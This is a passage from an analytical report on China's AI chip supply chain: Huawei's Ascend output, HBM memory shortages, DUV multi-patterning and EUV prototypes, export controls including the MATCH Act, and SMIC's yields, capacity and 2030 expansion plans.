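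Huawei can't simply use its stockpiled memory in its new chips. The version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's estimate has room for four stacks of 24 gigabytes each, while the stockpiled stacks hold 16 gigabytes each and are too slow. The older 910C was designed for those stacks, so Huawei has a reason to keep making that chip until the stockpile runs out.

The old TSMC dies don't fit the 950 either, because it has a new design. If SMIC makes all the 950's dies, at least 70 percent of the Ascend chips produced in 2026 have logic dies made in China, regardless of who made the dies in the 910Cs. Tobin's statement about TSMC therefore described the chips Huawei sold in 2025 better than those it was starting to make when she wrote.

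### Why 2025 is a poor test of self-sufficiency

The 40,000 HBM stacks expected from CXMT in 2025 were enough for only 5,000 910Cs before losses. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends that year, so more than 99 percent of them needed foreign memory. Samsung had exported most of that memory the year before, so the 800,000 figure is a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing.

SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei had enough logic dies, from those TSMC had supplied and those SMIC was producing, to make 1.175 million chips in 2025 if it had also had enough HBM. Huawei may have used many TSMC dies because it had already paid for them, so finding one in a 910C doesn't show that SMIC was unable to make it.

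Total output is also misleading for 2026. It understates the growth in chips with Chinese memory, which may go from about 5,000 to almost a million while the total rises from 800,000 to 1.5 million. It also overstates what Huawei can repeat, because part of it came from the stockpile. To replace the 510,000 chips that have foreign HBM with the same number of 950DTs, Huawei would need about 2.6 million more Chinese stacks, allowing for packaging losses, which is more than CXMT's entire projected output for 2026.

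The first full year without the stockpile should be 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply 750,000 Ascends with HBM of any kind in 2026, and Huawei can match that in 2027 only if it gets much more memory from Chinese factories or smugglers. Teardowns of the new chips could show where the memory came from, but Huawei's shipment figures won't.

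## Printing circuits without ASML's best machines

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is nearly gone, so SMIC has to print the logic dies for new Ascend chips without EUV. It makes 7 nm dies on DUV machines by printing the densest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more dies. China already owns enough of these machines to print far more AI dies than it can supply with memory, but without EUV each die will stay much weaker than Nvidia's.

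### How a scanner prints a layer

For each layer, a coating machine (the track) first spreads a light-sensitive film called photoresist over the wafer and bakes it. The wafer then moves into the lithography machine, or scanner. Light shines through a mask carrying the layer's pattern, and lenses shrink the image onto a small patch of the wafer. The scanner repeats this patch by patch until it has covered the wafer. The wafer then returns to the track, where a chemical washes away the photoresist that the light has altered, leaving the wafer ready for etching.

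Chipmakers describe how fine a pattern is by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of a line, and the smallest half-pitch a scanner can print is

$$\text{smallest half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor *k*₁ covers the rest of the process, including the resist and the angle at which light strikes the mask. Engineers can lower it to a physical limit of 0.25, according to SemiAnalysis' early 2023 article *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*.

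The film of water in an immersion DUV scanner raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. A standard EUV machine manages only 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter:

$$\text{Immersion DUV: } 0.266 \times \frac{193}{1.35} \approx 38 \text{ nm} \qquad \text{EUV: } 0.32 \times \frac{13.5}{0.33} \approx 13 \text{ nm}$$

Immersion scanners have little room to improve, since even a *k*₁ of 0.25 would only get them to a half-pitch of 36 nm. The tightest wires have a half-pitch of 20 nm in TSMC's 7 nm process and 14 nm in its 5 nm process. An EUV machine can print wires this fine in a single pass, but an immersion scanner cannot.

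### Getting below the DUV limit

Multi-patterning gets around this by splitting a dense layer into several passes. In the simplest version, the factory prints and etches every second line, then prints the remaining lines in the gaps, so each pass only has to print lines at twice the final spacing. Another version uses a printed line as a template. Deposition tools coat both its sides with a thin film, and etching tools then remove the line, leaving the film from each side as two new lines. Repeating the process turns one printed line into four.

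SemiAnalysis noted that TSMC and SMIC both used this fourfold method to reach 7 nm without EUV. A 5 nm process has a 14 nm half-pitch, so the scanner would have to print a starting pattern of 56 nm, which is well within its range. The scanner's resolution is therefore fine enough for SMIC to make 5 nm chips, and the bigger obstacles are cost and errors.

The film sets the spacing of the lines, but the factory needs further passes to cut them wherever a wire should end. According to a published comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, a DUV-only 7 nm process needs about 19 multi-patterning masks up to the second layer of wiring. A similar TSMC process with EUV needs about 10 masks.

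The pattern from each mask has to line up with what is already on the wafer. ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion machine from 2022, can be off by 1.5 nm, which is more than a tenth of the width of a 14 nm wire. Each pass can also introduce defects. If each of the nine extra masks ruined 1 percent of the dies, the factory would lose almost 9 percent of them.

Extra passes also take machine time. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimate that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many immersion scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. But SemiAnalysis calculated that doubling the cost of lithography would make a 14 nm wafer only about 19 percent more expensive, an increase a government could easily subsidise.

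### What ASML may sell to China

According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, SMIC was due to receive China's first EUV machine in 2019, but American pressure stopped the shipment. The Dutch government has not licensed an EUV export to China since, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer there.

DUV controls came later and have more gaps. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to the whole of China. ASML said its machines contained little American technology and it could still ship everything except EUV from the Netherlands. American officials could have disputed this, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer develops its light sources in San Diego, but they negotiated instead. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the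 best immersion machines that year and extended the requirement to older ones in September 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled machines in the meantime.

CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) explains that current rules ban all sales of the most advanced immersion machines to China, but ban sales of less advanced ones only to named companies. Other Chinese companies can still buy the NXT:1980Di, a 2015 model that can print 7 nm chips with multi-patterning. In December 2024, the United States also restricted software that would help convert DUV machines for this work, but Chinese engineers have reportedly written their own.

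Tom's Hardware reports that ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on the machines it has already sold, but not to upgrade their performance beyond narrow limits. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said that it can service most of its machines in China, though without American spare parts that fall under export controls. CNAS cites an expert who says the machines need ASML's attention about every six months, and argues that without it they would degrade significantly within a year. That may underestimate Chinese engineers, since some factories already keep older machines running with independent technicians and grey-market parts.

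### The MATCH Act and ASML's China business

The MATCH Act, which members of both American parties introduced in April 2026, would close most of these gaps. As introduced, it would ban the sale and servicing of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. A later administration would also need Congress to lift restrictions on five companies named in the bill, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States applied its own controls to their companies' machines.

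On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). By then negotiators had softened the servicing ban so that ASML could service restricted machines with American permission. Lawmakers hoped to vote before the holiday recess, and as of 5 December the act was not yet law.

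Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the act would only speed up Chinese competitors.

China bought 41 percent of the systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, and ASML expects it to account for about 20 percent of total sales in 2026. The decline in dollars is much smaller because ASML's sales elsewhere have grown quickly. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's total sales to China in 2024 at nearly $12 billion. A fifth of the €43 billion to €45 billion in total sales that ASML forecast for 2026 would be about €9 billion, or roughly $10 billion.

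Estimates differ on how much of this business the act would cost ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, which is nearly all of it. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan expects ASML to lose 10 percent of its 2028 revenue, equal to about half of China's current share.

### The machines China already owns

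Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. About 270 of them are ASML scanners that can print 7 nm chips, according to the Tom's Hardware headline that count comes from. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that close to 90 went to China.

One machine can make at most 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7 nm logic wafer goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and repeating the dozen most critical ones two to four times brings the total to roughly 100 passes. Some of these can run on simpler machines, so 100 is a cautious figure for immersion scanners. If each machine works at half its maximum rate, SMIC's estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month would need

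$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 12 \times 100}{0.5 \times 2.4 \text{ million}} = 60 \text{ machines}$$

That is less than a fifth of the fleet. Huawei's AI chips need far fewer machines. Fedasiuk and Torres put the company's 2026 target at 1.6 million logic dies. If a wafer holds 80 of the 910C's large dies and 47 percent of them work, four machines could print that many. Even if only 10 percent worked, 17 machines would be enough.

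The other machines are already printing DRAM, phone processors and ordinary chips for many companies, and a factory that reassigned them would also need more etching and inspection tools. Still, SemiAnalysis thought in early 2023 that SMIC could make well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by reorganising the DUV machines it already had. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to limit Huawei's output of dies, while a ban on servicing could limit it much sooner.

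### Chinese DUV machines

Chinese officials founded Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) in 2002 to build a domestic scanner, and Made in China 2025 called for domestic immersion machines before 2025, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes. SMEE has had the most success with simple machines for packaging. The 90 nm scanner it prototyped in 2011 has had negligible sales, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. An executive at another toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine still didn't work properly a year after installation.

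In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced a 28 nm machine and quickly deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract for a much less advanced scanner. Its alignment error is 15 nm, which is more than the width of a wire in a 5 nm chip.

Yuliangsheng, founded in 2022, seems to have moved faster. Its parent, SiCarrier, grew out of Huawei and makes many other chipmaking tools. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that the Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008.

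Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company that has reportedly started making immersion scanners, took in engineers from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned about five machines for 2026 and 20 for 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to a report by The Information summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. Five machines would be less than 4 percent of the roughly 130 that ASML ships in a year, and the factories will use them for testing before production.

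Twenty machines could print about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month, a third of SMIC's estimated capacity, if they worked as well as ASML's do at half their maximum rate. They almost certainly won't work that well at first. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or alignment, and many critical parts reportedly come from Japan, which could cut them off with new export controls.

To be free of foreign control, a Chinese scanner would also need a Chinese track, light source and photoresist. Tokyo Electron supplied 89 percent of the world's tracks in 2022. Three foreign-owned firms sell more than 80 percent of the lasers, and Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for immersion photoresist.

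In 2025 domestic suppliers provided more than 40 percent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese factories bought, but only 18 percent of the lithography equipment, and most of that was for old processes and packaging. Naura became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment that year. A factory can replace an etching tool with a slightly worse one and still make most of its chips, but a misaligned scanner ruins layers across the wafer.

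### The EUV prototype

EUV is much harder. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into 200,000°C plasma that gives off EUV light. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses. ASML's version has more than 100,000 parts and relies on 5,100 suppliers.

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The team had failed to make it as small as ASML's machine and then enlarged it to get more power, so it filled most of a factory floor. The team used parts from older ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries, and struggled to obtain mirrors as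 good as those from ASML's German supplier, Zeiss.

The light source also needs more power. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver about 600. With a sixth of the power and the same resist, each exposure takes about six times as long. It isn't clear whether the Shenzhen prototype uses the Harbin design.

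ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and shipped demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. In those 13 years, ASML had to make the machines fast and reliable enough to be profitable in factories that run day and night. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going, and TSMC's engineers worked with ASML's to find out whether faults came from the scanner or from another step in the process. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon never reached commercial production with EUV.

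The Chinese government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Even then, such a machine would be of little use to a factory. It would show that the mirrors, light source and wafer stage work together, as ASML's demonstration machines already had.

### Forecasts for Chinese machines

| Forecaster | Date | DUV | EUV |
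|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's chief executive | 2024 | – | China 10 to 15 years behind |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | – | Working chips by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm production around 2035 | Large-scale 5 nm production in the late 2030s |

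AI Futures Project used ASML's history in two ways. One was to match China's best machine to an old ASML model and assume China would take as long as ASML did to advance from there. It matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's 2007 immersion machines. ASML launched the NXT:1980Di eight years after those machines, and TSMC started 7 nm production three years later, so China would reach that stage between 2033 and 2036. For EUV, it matched the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC started making 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years later, so China would do the same between 2037 and 2039.

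The group also took the dates when Chinese work began and added the time the whole industry had needed, which gave 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2038 to 2044 for EUV. These dates are less convincing because they depend on which event counts as the start. For EUV, the group used either the publication of Made in China 2025 or Huawei's deeper involvement from 2021.

Most of the forecasts are compatible. ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 and AI Futures Project about the late 2030s. They do disagree about DUV, where 2035 looks somewhat late because ASML wasn't in a hurry. Its customers had no use for 7 nm production in 2010, whereas SMIC already runs a 7 nm process on ASML machines and mainly needs a Chinese scanner for it. But "fully Chinese" by 2030 would also require resist and lasers that domestic suppliers are far from making in volume.

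Chinese industry leaders are fairly cautious. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a design-software firm called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Academics and executives suggested in a Chinese journal that the industry aim for stable 14 nm production and a trial 7 nm line with only domestic equipment, apparently by 2030. That would put large-scale production in the early 2030s. Lee Haiming of the state-owned foundry Chongqing Xinlian also said in March that China was five to ten years behind in data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years*.

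The late 2030s remain the best guess for Chinese EUV. Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches worked and can skip some dead ends, such as the xenon that ASML tried before tin. AI may also speed up the software and simulations. But Chinese suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss had when it started on EUV, and a delay in one part can hold up the whole machine. Orders from SMIC would be better evidence of progress than announcements. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that earlier claims of Chinese 5 nm lithography turned out to be false.

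### Lithography and the memory shortage

Fedasiuk and Torres treat logic as the most consequential of three bottlenecks, ahead of memory and packaging. In 2026, however, memory limited the number of chips Huawei could make more than logic did, because Huawei had many more dies than HBM. DRAM factories also use immersion scanners, but a shortage of scanners seems unlikely to be the main cause of the HBM shortage. CXMT was heading for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and expected to use at most 30,000 of them for HBM. It already prints plenty of DRAM, although not all of it is suitable for stacking.

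By a rough calculation, China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much larger than its shortage of lithography machines. To match the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, Huawei would need 46 million Ascend 950DTs, with 92 million logic dies. About 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 64 percent of the dies worked, about 85 immersion machines running at half their maximum rate could print enough. If only 20 percent worked, Huawei would need about 270 machines, most of the Chinese fleet. The chips would also need 184 million HBM stacks, more than 80 times CXMT's projected output for the year.

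The lack of EUV worsens that memory shortage because weaker dies mean more packages, and each package needs its own HBM. Nvidia gets the same computing power from 5.9 million.

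## SMIC's yield, capacity and plans for 2030

SMIC can make more AI dies than Huawei has memory for, but many don't work, and about 15 Chinese chip designers want wafers from the same production lines. China reportedly plans to greatly increase its output of these wafers by 2030. The first target looks achievable by about 2028, but the final target almost certainly isn't achievable.

### The N+2 and N+3 processes

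SMIC has developed three versions of its 7 nm technology, called N+1, N+2 and N+3. Huawei first sold a chip made on N+2, the Kirin 9000S phone processor, in 2023, and SMIC used the same process for its share of the dies in the 910C. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the newer N+3 in another phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and found it much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei also uses N+3 for the Ascend 950.

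The most detailed public measurements come from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown. Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 and a cheap phone chip that TSMC made on N6, a refined 7 nm process that uses some EUV. SMIC's N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than N6's 108 million but only half as many as the process for Nvidia's Rubin, which has about 224 million.

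Chip designers build circuits from standard cells, small blocks of transistors laid out in rows. Between N+2 and N+3, SMIC reduced the row height from 252 to 228 nm and the spacing of the transistor gates from about 63 to 57 nm, so the same circuit takes up 18 percent less area. It also put electrical contacts directly on top of the gates, whereas N6 has them to one side. The lowest wires are 32.5 nm apart, which requires fourfold multi-patterning, while twofold is enough for N6.

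The Kirin 9030 uses a lot of power for the work it does. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt, or more than five times as much for the same energy. Apple's design and TSMC's newer process each explain part of the difference, but even Apple's M1 from 2020 was 57 percent faster at a similar 4.5 watts. The Kirin's smaller cores also failed to hold their rated top speeds, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to heat, power or stability limits. An Ascend made on the same process will probably also need more electricity and cooling than a TSMC-made chip doing the same work.

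SMIC could still pack transistors more densely without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, and an N+5 could reach 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. N+4 would need fourfold patterning on more layers, and they expect it to take longer and cost more than N+3 did. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

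### Why large dies fail more often

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that SMIC could make production-quality phone processors on N+3, but that the process would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because their dies are much larger and too few would work.

If defects land on a wafer at random, and a single one ruins a die, the share of dies that work is

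$$Y = e^{-D \times A}$$

Here *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Suppose that 70 percent of Kirin 9030 dies work, as Epoch AI assumes. The die measures about 137 square millimetres, or 1.37 square centimetres, so

$$D = \frac{-\ln 0.7}{1.37} \approx 0.26$$

At the same defect rate, the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would have a yield of

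$$Y = e^{-0.26 \times 4} \approx 35\%$$

The table applies this defect rate to four sizes of die.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 137 | 460 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Close to the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

These figures are only illustrative, because SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate. If 47 percent of the 910C's dies work, as in the earlier estimate of Huawei's output, the defect rate is less than half as high. The formula also somewhat underestimates the share of usable dies, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and Huawei can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip.

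At two dies per chip, a wafer would be enough for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Together, the seven 910Cs would have about as much computing power as six H100s, while the 25 950s would match more than twelve. Smaller dies therefore give Huawei about twice as much computing power per wafer.

In May, TechInsights was more optimistic about this approach, saying in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) that smaller dies and advanced packaging would let Chinese companies reach reasonable yields and large volumes. Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR by then. The March verdict is probably right for dies near the maximum size, but it was too pessimistic about the smaller ones Huawei had chosen.

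### Reported yields

Most reports put the yield of Chinese AI chips at SMIC between 20 and 40 percent. The highest of these figures comes from the Financial Times. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, the newspaper reported in early 2025 that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40 percent and that Huawei was aiming for 60. TrendForce adds that the yield had been 20 percent a year earlier. Morgan Stanley expected 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware puts the yield of Cambricon's chips at about 20 percent.

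Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a defective chip. A Korean report said that four out of five Ascend 910Bs were defective. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, those chips were described as unusable in some translations of the report, but in others as usable with some cores switched off or at lower speeds. Tom's Hardware doubted that only a fifth were usable, since production would then make no financial sense.

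Reports also confuse the yield of dies with the yield of finished chips. About a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging, so if 40 percent was the yield of finished chips, about 53 percent of the dies worked. TrendForce described N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes, so a yield figure for N+2 could also overstate the yield of N+3.

Rumours about SMIC's 5 nm-class process vary even more. Sohail reports in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* that a tipster claimed a yield of 60 to 70 percent and that others disputed it. In a Korean article reposted on the forum SemiWiki, the expected yield was about 30 percent and the expected price was 50 percent above TSMC's.

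The 40 percent figure is the most believable one for the 910C, because the Financial Times also reported that the Ascend line had become profitable for the first time. If 40 percent is the die yield, the formula implies that at the same defect rate, 83 percent of phone dies and 58 percent of the 950's dies would work. N+3 was newer, so its yields were probably lower at first.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC can process

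SMIC publishes its total capacity but not its capacity at 7 nm, and an executive told Nikkei Asia that the company avoids calling any of its factories "advanced". Outside estimates of its 7 nm capacity differ by a factor of three or more.

| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| UBS | "Advanced" factories in China | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 (target) |
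| Nikkei Asia | China's output of advanced wafers | – | Under 20,000 early in the year | 100,000 by 2027 or 2028 (target) |

All the figures are in wafers a month. SemiAnalysis bases its numbers, which it calls conservative, on its own model of SMIC's factories. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* relies on two unnamed people. UBS relied on conversations with people in the industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

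Tom's Hardware reads the UBS figures as total capacity at 28 nm and below, which would leave much less than 50,000 for 7 nm. But UBS wrote of "combined capacity expansion", which could mean the capacity added each year. That reading fits its 2027 figure of 150,000 better, since additions of 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026 would add up to 80,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

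Nikkei Asia's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity, which may explain part of the gap. A production line that is missing a machine can count as capacity but produce nothing. SMIC's total capacity was equivalent to about 500,000 standard 12-inch wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, so 60,000 would be 12 percent of it and 20,000 would be 4 percent.

Huawei's AI chip output can't settle the question because it requires so few wafers. At 25 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,600 wafers a month before packaging losses. Even if Nikkei Asia is right and the earlier estimate of 10 million good dies a year is three times too high, Huawei would still have more dies than it could match with Chinese memory.

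### SMIC's finances and the queue for its 7 nm lines

SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 34 percent more than a year earlier, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 凤凰网财经. Operating profit doubled to $710 million. SMIC ran its factories at 97.3 percent of capacity, up from 93.7 percent in the previous quarter.

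These figures cover every process SMIC runs, and simpler chips seem to have driven much of the growth. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reported that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said AI-related demand, including for power-control chips, specialised memory and controllers, had grown faster than expected. AI servers need these parts as well as processors. SMIC made room for them by producing fewer phone chips, whose share of its wafer revenue fell to 14 percent from 21.5 percent a year earlier.

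SMIC has been able to charge more because its factories are almost full. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that the company told customers to expect "fairer pricing" in August. 付 and 王 (2026) write in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a note for the brokerage Everbright Securities, that the increases are taking effect in batches. SMIC expects higher prices and a more valuable mix of products to add 2 to 3 percent to its fourth-quarter revenue, and larger shipments to add about the same amount.

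Expansion is also raising SMIC's costs. Depreciation, the accounting charge for factories and machines as they age, was about 42 percent of its cost of sales in the third quarter, and Zhao expected it to rise by about 30 percent over the full year. SMIC forecast that its gross margin would fall from 29.9 percent to between 26 and 28 percent in the fourth quarter, according to *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* (文, 2026).

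Zhao expects supplies for AI to stay tight through 2027, according to *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026). He thinks that memory supply will catch up with demand in the second half of 2028 or slightly earlier, but that processors may remain scarce after that.

Liang and Li argued in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026) that this capacity limited Chinese designers more immediately than their own skills did. Central and local officials help decide who gets it. According to Nikkei Asia, Huawei receives the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. The queue will probably grow now that TSMC has begun halting some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below.

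Huawei gets SMIC's wafers first, so it runs short of memory before it runs short of wafers, but a smaller designer may run short of wafers first. Low yields add to the shortage because a designer such as Cambricon needs twice as many wafers at a 20 percent yield as at 40 percent to get the same number of working dies. AI chips also compete for wafers with phone processors, which SemiAnalysis said in 2025 made better business sense for SMIC because their smaller dies had better yields.

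### The plan for 2030

Two people told Nikkei Asia that China aimed to raise its output of advanced wafers from fewer than 20,000 a month to 100,000 within one to two years. One of them said the country also wanted to add 500,000 more by 2030, for a total of about 600,000. The plan covers chips with 7 nm or 5 nm performance, including phone processors, server processors and AI chips. It became public in February 2026, when TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) summarised the Nikkei report.

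| Company | Location | Role in the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai and Beijing | Copying its Shanghai 7 nm lines in Beijing and developing a 5 nm-class process |
| Hua Hong | Shanghai | Moving from older chips to advanced ones with Huawei's help |
| PengXinWei | Southern China | Research and pilot lines for Huawei's chips |
| Dongguan Guangmao | Dongguan, southern China | Planning chips more advanced than 10 nm |
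| JHICC | Fujian province | Testing Chinese tools and materials on a working production line |

Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry and had specialised in older processes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to it on the government's orders, which would save Hua Hong years of development. Tom's Hardware reported in early 2026 that Hua Hong was expanding its capacity at 28 and 22 nm, which are far less advanced than N+2 and N+3.

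Huawei may also add capacity. According to TrendForce (2025), the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. At full output, the three could exceed the capacity of SMIC's comparable lines at the time of the report. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei owns and runs these factories. It estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August 2026, so Huawei's factories had probably not reached large volumes.

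### What the extra wafers would need

The shortage of lithography machines alone makes the 2030 target unrealistic. By the earlier estimate, one immersion scanner can process about 1,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, so 100,000 wafers a month would take about 100 of the roughly 270 suitable ASML scanners in China. For 600,000 wafers a month, Chinese companies would need about 600 scanners, more than twice as many as they have, even if none were used to make DRAM. The MATCH Act would end ASML's sales of these machines to China, and Shanghai Aishengna plans to make only 20 scanners in 2027.

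A production line also cannot run if any other essential machine is missing. Early in 2026, Zhao said that SMIC had bought some key equipment in advance but might not receive the supporting equipment needed to use it that year. By November, some of SMIC's orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive. A machine ordered then would reach the factory around the end of 2028, and SMIC would still have to install it and raise the yield. Chinese toolmakers could shorten some of these waits. American Affairs expects that by 2028 a new Chinese factory will be able to buy half of its tools from them.

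SMIC's spending gives a rough idea of what new capacity costs. According to TrendForce, it invested $8.1 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about the same in 2026, when it expected to add capacity for around 40,000 12-inch wafers a month. That is about $200 million for every 1,000 wafers a month, mostly on older processes that need fewer steps. At the same price, capacity for another 500,000 wafers a month would cost $100 billion, slightly more than the Big Fund raised in all three rounds. The Chinese state could find that much money, but the new capacity would have to be as large as all of SMIC's today.

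New factories need experienced engineers too. SMIC's other co-chief executive, Liang Mong-Song, advised the Beijing plants on copying the Shanghai process, and SMIC had years of practice at 7 nm by then. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked companies are starting with much less experience. If China spreads its few 7 nm specialists across five companies, yields at the new plants will probably be low at first, and the number of working dies will grow more slowly than the number of wafers.

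The 100,000-wafer target is more realistic. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC alone to reach 80,000 in 2027, and Huawei's factories could supply the rest if they can get the tools. Even 200,000 wafers a month by 2030 would use about three-quarters of the suitable ASML scanners that Chinese companies own today.

Most of those wafers couldn't become AI chips with HBM unless Chinese memory production also grew enormously. At 25 chips per wafer and four HBM stacks per chip, as in the smaller version of the 950DT, each wafer needs 100 stacks. CXMT's projected 2.2 million stacks for 2026 would be enough for 22,000 wafers a year, or fewer than 2,000 a month.

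## Making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it

CXMT, the Chinese company closest to making HBM in volume, reportedly began mass production of a competitive version only in November 2026, and by every estimate more than half of its output fails. Packaging is a smaller problem for China, since its companies have decades of practice and can still buy most of the tools.

### Why memory speed limits an AI chip

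To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from its memory. One user's answer therefore can't appear faster than

$$\text{tokens per second} = \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

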